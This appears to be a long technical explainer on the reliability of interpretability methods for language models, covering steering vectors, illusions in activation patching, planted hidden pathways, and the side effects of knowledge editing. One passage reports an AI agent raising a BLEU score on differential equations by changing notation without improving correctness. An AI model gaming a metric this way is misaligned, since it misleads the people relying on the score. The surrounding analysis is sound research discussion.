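To steer the model on a new prompt, researchers add this vector v to the state h at the same layer, giving h + αv, and let the later layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards informality.

This average doesn't isolate formality, because an email and a text message also differ in length, layout and audience, and v includes every difference that is consistent across the pairs. If some of those differences have no effect on the later layers, v would steer just as well without them.

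### Why the vector is not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into a general result. For a small change in the state, the logits o change roughly in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each token's logit changes with each coordinate of the state. Suppose the later layers ignore some vector n, so that Jn = 0. Then

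J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and, to first order, v + n steers exactly as v does. Since n can have any length, one ignored direction is enough to give infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. If the later layers read only the first two of three coordinates, for example, then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7) have the same effect, although they point about 72° apart.

The algebra is sound, but it requires an n that the later layers ignore on every prompt, and there may not be one. J has one row per vocabulary token, so it has many more rows than columns and can give a nonzero output for every direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small after layer 8 and found no direction that all the later components ignore.

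Venkatesh and Kurapath measured where activations vary, which does not show which directions affect later layers. Over 200 prompts, the activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. The paper treats the remaining dimensions as inert, but later layers may respond strongly to a direction along which activations barely vary on these prompts. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation vector, the 200 vectors could vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model.

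A weaker argument for non-uniqueness applies even if the model ignores no directions. Suppose a researcher judges steering by one number per prompt, such as a logit difference, on 100 prompts. To first order, a change to v leaves each number fixed if it satisfies one linear condition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the changes that satisfy all 100 conditions form a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions, so a test of this size cannot pick out one direction.

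### Equivalent, or equally weak?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their result on Llama and Qwen with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each v from 50 prompt pairs at the middle layer and used classifiers to score the steered models' text. They compared steering with v to steering with an altered or different vector, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. They counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

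| Compared with v | Cohen's d, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| v plus a random unit vector at right angles (average of 10) | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| v plus a random unit vector at right angles (average of 50) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| The main direction of variation in the same activations | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| v plus a vector at right angles, on three sets of prompts | Up to about 0.7 |

All of these figures compare one steered model with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v raises a trait score by 0.15 standard deviations over no steering, and the altered vector raises it by 0.05. The difference of 0.10 would count as equivalence, but by the same standard both vectors would be equivalent to no steering. The paper says that its vectors reliably shift behaviour, and it plots the scores for strengths from 0 to 3. However, none of its tables gives v's effect size on the trait scores relative to no steering,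 which is needed to support a claim of equivalence.

The comparison with the main direction of variation adds to the doubt. For sentiment in Llama, this direction pointed largely opposite to v (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the scores differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath see this as their most striking case of equivalence. But the sign of a main direction of variation is arbitrary, because the method that finds it could equally return its negative. If the direction raised sentiment as much as v did, its negative should lower it. The simplest explanation is that neither vector moved the score much.

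The length of the added vector also matters. It was 1 in the main tests, but the formula for v does not fix the length of v. If v was much longer than 1, the altered vector was almost the same as v. The paper attributes the differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness to noisier classifiers, but extra noise would normally reduce Cohen's d because the standard deviation is in the denominator.

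The logits provide better evidence, because the paper does report the effect of v itself on them. In this test, the added vector was at right angles to v and equally long. Adding it moved the logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far in Qwen as v had moved them from the unsteered state, and 0.54 to 0.84 times as far in Llama. So v did change the output, but the later layers also responded substantially to the vector at right angles to it.

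Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from a different ratio. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more than adding a vector at right angles to v did, and the ratio of the smaller change to the larger ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But the replacement also removes v. If all these vectors moved the logits equally far in unrelated directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the model ignored none of them. The ratios in Qwen were close to this value, ranging from 0.67 to 0.73.

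The experiments therefore give little support to the idea of a vast ignored space. They fit the weaker argument better, because trait scores are coarse and quite different outputs can receive the same score. Even the weaker argument undermines the inference from "this vector makes the model formal" to "this is the model's direction for formality".

### How an unread direction can drive a patch

When a researcher adds a fixed steering vector, any part of it that the later layers ignore is a harmless passenger. Patching along a direction is different, because the direction has two jobs. It determines how much the two runs differ, and it determines where that difference goes. For a direction d of length 1, a base state h and a source state h′, the patched state is

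h + (d·h′ − d·h)d

Patching an ignored part of d cannot affect the output directly, but that part can change how much of the rest of d the patch writes.

Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that returns its input. The input x produces the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is h₃ + 2h₂. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it *causally disconnected*. The second unit affects the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so they call it *dormant*. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

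Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x′ = 5.

| Direction patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two states differ by 4/√2 along the direction, entirely because of h₁. The patch multiplies this difference by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the state. The 2 added to h₁ has no effect, but the 2 added to h₂ raises the output by 4. The patched output is the same as the output for the source input, but the patch produces it through a dormant pathway, and h₃ keeps its old value.

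The outputs alone don't distinguish the last two rows, so a method that searches for a direction that produces the right output, such as distributed alignment search, could return either.

### The same effect in language models

MLP layers in transformers meet the conditions for this. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix must map at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to exactly zero. There is no such exact guarantee for directions in the residual stream.

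Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the Mary-and-John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the original study of the circuit found that it made no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn two directions that would transfer the position signal, one among this MLP layer's neurons and one in the residual stream just after it. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful patch reduces the right name's logit advantage over the other name, and a reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name.

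| What they patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP neurons | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The −8% means that patching the whole MLP layer *raised* the logit difference, so the model became slightly more confident in the right name. Patching a single direction inside the layer had the opposite effect and lowered the logit difference substantially. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's unread part was removed, but the read part was not completely dormant, since 13.5% remained.

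The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. "Unread" has a looser meaning there, covering anything that doesn't affect where the three main name movers attend. Makelov and colleagues also had independent evidence for this direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the heads that send the position signal write to it.

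Testing on new data does not expose the illusory direction, because the 46.7% comes from prompts with different names, objects and sentence patterns. The direction generalises because the position signal is present among the neurons. An MLP layer receives the signal from the residual stream, and some of it remains in neuron activity that the output matrix maps to zero. For almost any vector, there is also a pattern of neuron activity that writes it to the residual stream. Adding the two patterns gives a direction that appears to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

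They expect such directions in any MLP layer between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. In GPT-2 XL, they could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome" by patching one direction in an MLP layer. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the model doesn't read. Patching the whole layer hardly affected the difference between the two answers.

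This also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could insert facts into layers regardless of what causal tracing found there. A ROME edit adds a new output whenever the neuron activity for a subject occurs. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced such edits by intervening along one direction, and removing that direction's unread part reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. So an edit can take information about the Space Needle that the layer had not been using and connect it to "Paris". The edit still changes the model as intended, but it can do so even if the layer did not store the fact.

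### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another reading of their result. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. One could say that the first two units contain two strong signals that always cancel, and that the patch separates them. The MLP layer in GPT-2 Small might also contain cancelling signals.

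Wu and co-workers objected to the word "illusion" in a 2024 reply. They argued that such effects can be meaningful, and that substantiated cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", as Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). There is a good case for this position. The later layers respond to a dormant direction, so its effect is a fact about the trained network rather than an artefact of the patch. A direction is also dormant only relative to a set of prompts. One that never varies in sentences about Mary and John may carry information in other text.

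The toy network gives a further reason for doubt, because its labels depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden state can make the illusory direction the faithful one. One rotation that does this is:

| New coordinate | Value on input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 |
| b = (h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃)/√6 | 3x/√6 | 0 |
| c = (h₁ − h₂ − h₃)/√3 | 0 | −√3 |

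The network is the same and its output is still x, but in this description the supposedly illusory direction, a, carries the input to the output, while b is disconnected and c is dormant. The old h₃ equals (√2b − c)/√3, so it is now the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network's behaviour does not favour either description.

Makelov and colleagues reply that real models have natural boundaries between components, since heads and MLP layers appear to do different kinds of work. Making the MLP direction look faithful in the same way would require mixing an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream's. They also think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer along a path, and the experiment with random weights suggests that the direction depends little on what the layer learned.

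The argument against the patch is the better one if the claim is about mechanism. When the position signal changes in an ordinary run, the MLP layer's total contribution does not push the answer the way the patch does, so the patch's success is not evidence that the model uses the layer for this task. But this argument depends on treating the layer as a unit. Wu and co-workers' objection is stronger when it is aimed at the claim that the effect is unreal, because the patch is good evidence of what the network *could* do.

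### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the whole MLP layer suggests a general check, which Tanyel and Ayvaz develop. Copying the whole state at a site from one run into another involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from the network. A learned direction is only part of that state, so if intervening on the direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, the excess needs an explanation.

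Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which shows how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. To first order, the effects are

whole state: w·Δ

one direction d: (w·d)(d·Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the second quantity adds up to the first. So a part can exceed the whole only if the other parts together push the output back. The largest effect that any direction can have is

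½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ.

In the toy network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), so patching the whole state changes the output by 4. Patching along the direction with the largest effect, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), changes the output by 8.3, to 9.3, whereas the source input gives 5. A search that rewards larger changes would select this direction over h₃, even though patching h₃ gives the correct output of 5 and h₃ is the only component that both differs between the inputs and affects the output.

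Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first tested the final state, where patching the whole state must reproduce the source run's answer exactly. Directions learned by distributed alignment search with its usual objective had a larger effect than the whole-state patch in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median learned effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding the direction for making the source's answer more probable. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, the median difference between the two effects was 3.0%. The model and data were the same, so most of the excess came from the objective.

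In six smaller models, they compared patching the learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer and place in the sentence. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the answer although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change that swapping the whole input would cause.

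One example is a favourable film review in Qwen2.5 0.5B. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, the whole state accounted for about a tenth of the total effect of switching to a negative review, while the learned direction accounted for 86%. Holding all later attention weights at their original values reduced the direction's effect to 9%. The direction had worked mostly by changing how strongly later positions attended to other positions, including how strongly the last word attended to the verb. Across all the sites in the six models, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess.

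Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect, and attributing any amount by which the learned effect is larger to the choice of direction. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, the learned effect should not count as evidence that the network uses the site. This check correctly excludes the learned effect in Makelov and colleagues' MLP layer, where intervening on the learned direction lowers the logit difference by 46.7% but intervening on the whole layer raises it by 8%.

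But the check concerns the size of an effect, so a faithful direction can fail it and an illusory direction can pass it. Patching along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, patching along the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 4, as does patching the whole state. The check is most useful for showing that a large effect is not especially strong evidence. Showing which direction the model uses also requires other tests.

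This check also uses patching, so its numbers do not carry over to added steering vectors. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched along a difference of averages, the usual way to extract a steering vector, and the total effect was 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole states. Patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two, which also needs no training, gave 2.11 times. A difference of averages is therefore less likely to exaggerate an effect than a direction chosen for its effect, though it can still include differences unrelated to the trait.

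### Harmless and harmful departures

The state (3, 2, 1) in the toy network cannot occur in an ordinary run, because the first and third units are always equal and the second is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often produce such states. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius r. If a patch takes the first coordinate from a state at the right-hand edge and the second from a state at the top, the result lies outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates in all combinations will eventually produce a state outside the normal region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

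They also found that three methods researchers use on real models produce states that depart from ordinary ones: patching along an average difference, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered states differed from ordinary states more than two samples of ordinary states differed from each other.

Some departures are harmless. If a weight matrix W maps a vector n to zero, then W(h + n) = Wh, so adding n cannot change what W computes. Grant and colleagues call this kind of departure harmless. They call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or changes the model's behaviour in a way that the experiment does not reveal. If we want to know how the network normally carries x, then in the state (3, 2, 1) the change in h₁ from 1 to 3 is harmless and the change in h₂ from 0 to 2 is pernicious.

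The last condition matters because whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Adding n does not change the output of W, so it does not affect a claim about that output as a whole. It does change the individual products of weights and activations that sum to the output, so it may affect a claim about what a single weight contributes.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a training penalty that keeps patched states close to ordinary ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced departures from ordinary states without making the patches less accurate. But it reduces both harmless and harmful departures, so researchers cannot use it to determine which kind an existing result depended on.

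### Detecting the wrong route

To test whether anything can distinguish the two kinds, someone has to know which interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, arranged this by planting pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 7B. The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she". Each planted unit computes

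a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all the prompts, and the model's decisions stay the same, but an intervention that pushes x unusually far along u switches it on. Liu and Chen could then turn the planted units off and see whether a successful intervention still gave the intended answer. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

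An altered state's distance from ordinary states was not a useful warning sign that an intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest ordinary state had an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, worse than guessing. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to leave the state closer to ordinary states than genuine successes did. A small push in a sensitive direction is harder to see at the site of the patch than a large, harmless departure.

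Their own detector looks at what happens downstream. It reruns the patched model while keeping every later neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and calculates

score = (logit difference − logit difference with neurons kept in range) / typical logit difference

If an intervention produces a logit difference of 4 and keeping the neurons in range reduces it to 1, the drop is 3. Dividing that by the typical difference of 5 gives a score of 0.6. A high score means the decision depended on abnormal activity.

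This approach had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is an upper limit, because restricting a silent planted unit to its normal range amounts to switching it off, which is nearly how they defined the right answer. A harder test used pathways spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within their normal range, so only the combination was abnormal. The AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version, which first moves the later activity towards that of similar ordinary examples, did better in several cases but scored only 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen.

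Liu and Chen also found that searches tend to find hidden pathways. When they trained distributed alignment search on the pronoun task with the more visible of these pathways in place, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from them. In GPT-2 Small, penalising abnormal downstream activity reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

Because the pathways were planted, these results do not show how often a search finds such a pathway in an unmodified model. Wu and co-workers had questioned how common such cases are in practice, and Liu and Chen's results partly support them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction that carries the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement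 at the last token depended on abnormal activity.

The low figures do not rule out pathways that use normal values in abnormal combinations. They also may not rule out cases like the one Makelov and colleagues describe, where the patched MLP layer writes a position signal that the name movers already respond to. The later neurons may then look normal even though the signal came from a layer that does not normally supply it.

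## Whether only the target behaviour changes

An intervention can work through a model's ordinary pathways and still change far more than the experimenter intended. *Specificity* compares how much an intervention changes the target behaviour with how much it changes other behaviours at the same strength. Showing that an effect is localised requires both measurements.

### A large drop and a selective one

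Suppose a researcher ablates two sets of attention heads, one set at a time, and tests the model on a target task and an unrelated one.

| Ablated heads | Fall on the target task | Fall on the unrelated task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 40 points | 38 points | 2 points |
| Set B | 25 points | 1 point | 24 points |

Ablating set A lowers the target-task score by 40 points, and ablating set B lowers it by 25. If the two tasks are about equally fragile, general disruption would explain 38 points of the drop for set A but only 1 point of the drop for set B. The drop for set B is therefore better evidence that the ablated heads contribute specifically to the target task.

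The heads in set A may still matter for the target. Both tasks could depend on one compact mechanism, but this experiment cannot distinguish that from damage to the whole model. Set B's result also depends on which comparison task is used. A seriously damaged model can still do well on a very easy task, and its score cannot fall much on a task where it was already near chance, so the comparison task should be about as hard as the target.

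The target score may also measure something other than the target behaviour. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, had an AI agent edit a small mathematics model to raise its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised the score by 24% to 32% on second-order equations. But when the researchers substituted the answers back into the equations, the share of correct solutions had not improved. The edit had changed the model's notation, so its location is not evidence of where the model solves equations.

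### How researchers check an edit

Knowledge editing has the most developed set of checks. Take an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami:

| Check | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | The team Messi plays for | Inter Miami |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | Inter Miami |
| Consequence | The league Messi plays in | Changes to match |
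| Same subject, another relation | Messi's mother | Stays the same |
| Another subject, same relation | Another player's team | Stays the same |
| General ability | A broad multiple-choice exam | Stays the same |

Most papers call success on the edit itself "efficacy" or "reliability" and use "specificity" or "locality" for whether facts that should stay the same do so, but *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for success on the edit.

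The two standard datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, mainly test the edit, its paraphrases and unrelated facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that this leaves out *ripple effects*, the other facts that have to change if the edited one is true. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. Four cover facts that should change: logical consequences, two kinds of two-step question, and the edited fact with the subject called by another name. The other two cover facts that should stay the same, such as who the singer Prince's mother is after an edit to his siblings.

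### Ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy for the editing methods still ranged from 38% to 66%. For ROME in GPT-2, accuracy averaged 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of two-step question. It was 37.6% on other facts about the same subject, which should have stayed the same. ROME had therefore disturbed most of these facts, and a test on other subjects would have missed this.

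When a ROME edit failed one of these tests, the model usually gave a wrong answer different from its old one, or an evasive answer such as "unknown". In samples of 200 failures from each of three models, it gave its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases.

The models could often work out the consequences of the new fact when it was in the prompt. Prompts that began with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored on average more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the edit changes the model, not from an inability to draw the inference.

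Newer methods have not removed the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied ROME and four later methods to GPT-J. On average, the methods gave the right new value to 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME, only allows weight changes that leave a layer's outputs for a sample of other facts unchanged. In the paper's main experiment on Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 99.2% of the edits themselves but scored between 41.4% and 62.6% on the five measures of related facts. Even these scores overstate how well the edits spread to related facts, because the researchers also gave every method the neighbouring facts to edit.

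*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows how much the choice of test matters. After 100 edits, made one at a time, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models it covers scored a perfect 1.00 on keeping existing entries when an edit adds to a list, such as a person's siblings, but between 0.41 and 0.65 on other relations of the same subject.

### Good scores on unrelated facts

Tests on unrelated facts can show that an edit has no unwanted effects, but they don't measure whether it changes everything it should. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on these tests. So does an edit that takes effect only when the prompt contains the exact phrase from the edit, even though it leaves every fact that follows from the edited one unchanged.

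Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports some of the newest figures. The experiments taught models new facts and then asked two-step questions. If a model learns that Lena is now a citizen of Japan, it should be able to name the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. Japan is the *bridge* in this question, since the model has to reach it but should not give it as the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

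| Training method | Unrelated facts kept | Same relation, other subjects, kept | Two-step questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83% | 42% | 30% |
| CaKE, which adds practice questions | 82% | 39% | 27% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 92% | 66% | 71% |

The unedited model answered 54% of the same questions correctly from its original facts. That figure is the right baseline for the last column, because a model that often fails two-step questions would still fail many of them after a perfect edit.

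With AlphaEdit, the gap between preserving other facts and applying the edit where it is relevant is even wider. Across three models, it preserved 93% to 99% of unrelated facts and of facts about other subjects. But the edited models correctly answered only 2% to 12% of questions in which the edited subject was an unnamed intermediate step, such as a question that mentions a book when the edit concerns its author. Shi points out that the edit depends on the subject's name. This dependence protects other facts, but it also keeps the edit from acting when the name is missing.

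Shi also looked for the cause of the failures after fine-tuning. Patching showed that the model begins to use the bridge for the second step of the question in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, the model's state at the bridge was no closer to its normal state for "Japan" than before. Shi then replaced the fine-tuned state with that normal state and changed nothing else. Qwen's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could still take the second step, but fine-tuning had not produced the state required for it.

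Whether an edit's effect counts as narrow depends on how the target is defined. If the target is only the sentence "Lena is a citizen of Japan", a change in the model's answer about her head of state is a side effect, but if the target is the fact itself, the edit is incomplete without that change. A researcher has to decide which facts belong to the target before calculating specificity, because otherwise the same result can count for or against the edit.

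The choice of off-target tests also matters, because an edit does not disturb all other facts equally. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that the overlap between a model's internal representations of two facts helps predict whether editing one will disturb the other, although the evidence is correlational. *RippleBench* (2025) generates questions at increasing distances in meaning from the target, so researchers can plot damage against distance. An average over randomly chosen facts mostly reflects the facts that an edit is least likely to disturb.

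### General ability

Even tests of neighbouring facts can miss severe damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) applied 1,000 edits in sequence to each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of the five, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell to about chance. With AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 62.75% to 27.5%. Throughout these runs, success on the edits stayed at 100% and scores on neighbouring facts looked normal.

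The form of the tests may explain this. If a test only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, a model can pass it even when it would produce neither. Anand also ran AlphaEdit and MEMIT with 20,000 samples for protecting other facts instead of 100,000, so the published settings might do less harm. The smaller sample would not explain the third collapse, which came from fine-tuning.

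An unchanged exam score does not rule out side effects either. A gentler form of fine-tuning left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model became worse at judging which documents to believe about unedited facts. Anand tested this by giving it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% before the edits to 47.1% after them. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, also tripled, which was further damage that the MMLU score did not reflect.

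Anand found that a related side effect of MEMIT, which spreads its changes over five layers, came from the layers acting together. How strongly the model preferred a document to its own memory varied from fact to fact, and the edits reduced this variation to 62% of its original level. Applying any one layer's changes alone left the variation at between 97% and 103%, so testing single layers this way would have missed the side effect. Removing one layer's changes from the full set brought the variation back only to between 79% and 85%.

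### Neurons for facts and for grammar

Dai and co-workers (2022) proposed that a fact depends on a handful of *knowledge neurons* in the MLP layers. They scored each neuron by gradually raising its value from zero to its ordinary value w and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ = P(w) − P(0)

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's value. The right-hand side is the fall in probability when the neuron is set to zero, so the exact score measures the same thing as zero ablation and has the same weaknesses.

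Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", where only one form agrees with the noun. In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

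The number of neurons is small partly because the search keeps only those with high scores on a large enough share of the prompts, and adjusts that share until two to five remain. The small number is therefore not evidence of compactness. The consistency across word pairs is better evidence, since the procedure doesn't guarantee that the same neuron will keep appearing.

Setting the plural neuron to zero had a fairly specific effect. It made plural words such as "several" and "both" less probable, although the search for the neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". Most singular words became more probable, and words that go with either number changed little, except "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

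Editing the neurons changed probabilities but rarely changed the model's answer. Across four tests of agreement, the edits lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. The effect on facts was also weak. In earlier experiments, edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tested ROME, which nearly always changed the answer to the edited prompt but did much worse on equivalent statements. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit made it send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent those with "tooth pain" to a dentist. ROME depends on the subject's name, which would explain this second failure. Some of the tests are open to dispute, however, because the model also continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy",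 which is still true if a city can be the capital of two countries.

Niu and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their interventions failed to overturn the model's answers, which shows that the chosen neurons are not necessary, but other neurons may hold the same information. Finding neurons for grammar does not rule out neurons that store facts, since MLP layers could do both. But when an edit fails to carry over from "toothache" to "tooth pain", it has changed something narrower than the model's knowledge of who treats the pain, so its success on "toothache" cannot show where that knowledge is.

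### Double dissociation

If an intervention harms only one task, that task may simply be more fragile. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, therefore look for a *double dissociation*: lesion A harms task 1 but spares task 2, and lesion B does the reverse. In this invented example, both scores are 90 without damage.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 50 | 90 |
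| Lesion B | 90 | 50 |

Performance on task 1 is worse after lesion A than after lesion B, while performance on task 2 is worse after B than after A. The two tasks therefore cannot both depend on a single resource if having more of it never lowers either score. The task 1 result would mean that A leaves less of the resource than B, and the task 2 result would mean the opposite.

This argument compares each task across the two lesions, since comparing the tasks within each lesion is not enough. If the scores on tasks 1 and 2 are 60 and 95 after lesion A, and 40 and 30 after lesion B, then task 1 has the lower score after A and task 2 has the lower score after B. But both scores are lower after B than after A, so a single resource that both tasks use, and that B damages more, could explain all four scores.

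The traditional inference from a double dissociation is that there are separate modules, each specialised for one task. *Commentary on Thomas*, a response to an article on developmental disorders, objects to applying this logic uncritically to any disorder.

In 1994, Martha Farah challenged what she called the *locality assumption*, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. If this holds, the lost ability reveals what the damaged part did. But in an interactive system, the remaining parts receive different inputs and may behave differently, so the deficit reflects the response of the whole system. Self-repair in language models violates the same assumption.

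### Dissociation without modules

*Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), by David Plaut, argued against the inference by simulating a network that reads words. Damage to the network can selectively impair its reading of either concrete words, such as "table", or abstract ones, such as "truth". Neuropsychologists had seen both patterns in patients.

As *Commentary on Thomas* describes it, the network mapped the spelling of a word to its meaning through feed-forward connections, which pass activity onwards, and recurrent ones, which feed it back. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Here is a simplified version, with invented numbers for how much each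 pathway contributes to reading a word:

| | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward contribution | 40 | 70 |
| Recurrent contribution | 60 | 30 |
| Loss if half the feed-forward contribution goes | 20 | 35 |
| Loss if half the recurrent contribution goes | 30 | 15 |

The losses cross over, although both kinds of word use both pathways and neither has a module of its own.

Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that the apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism are just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions, and the difference between the damage to two tasks follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points. About 23 lesions will harm task 1 over 16 points more than task 2, and about 23 will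 do the reverse. Choosing one of each gives an apparent double dissociation. Neural network researchers can avoid this by choosing the lesions in advance, testing them on new prompts, and comparing them with random lesions.

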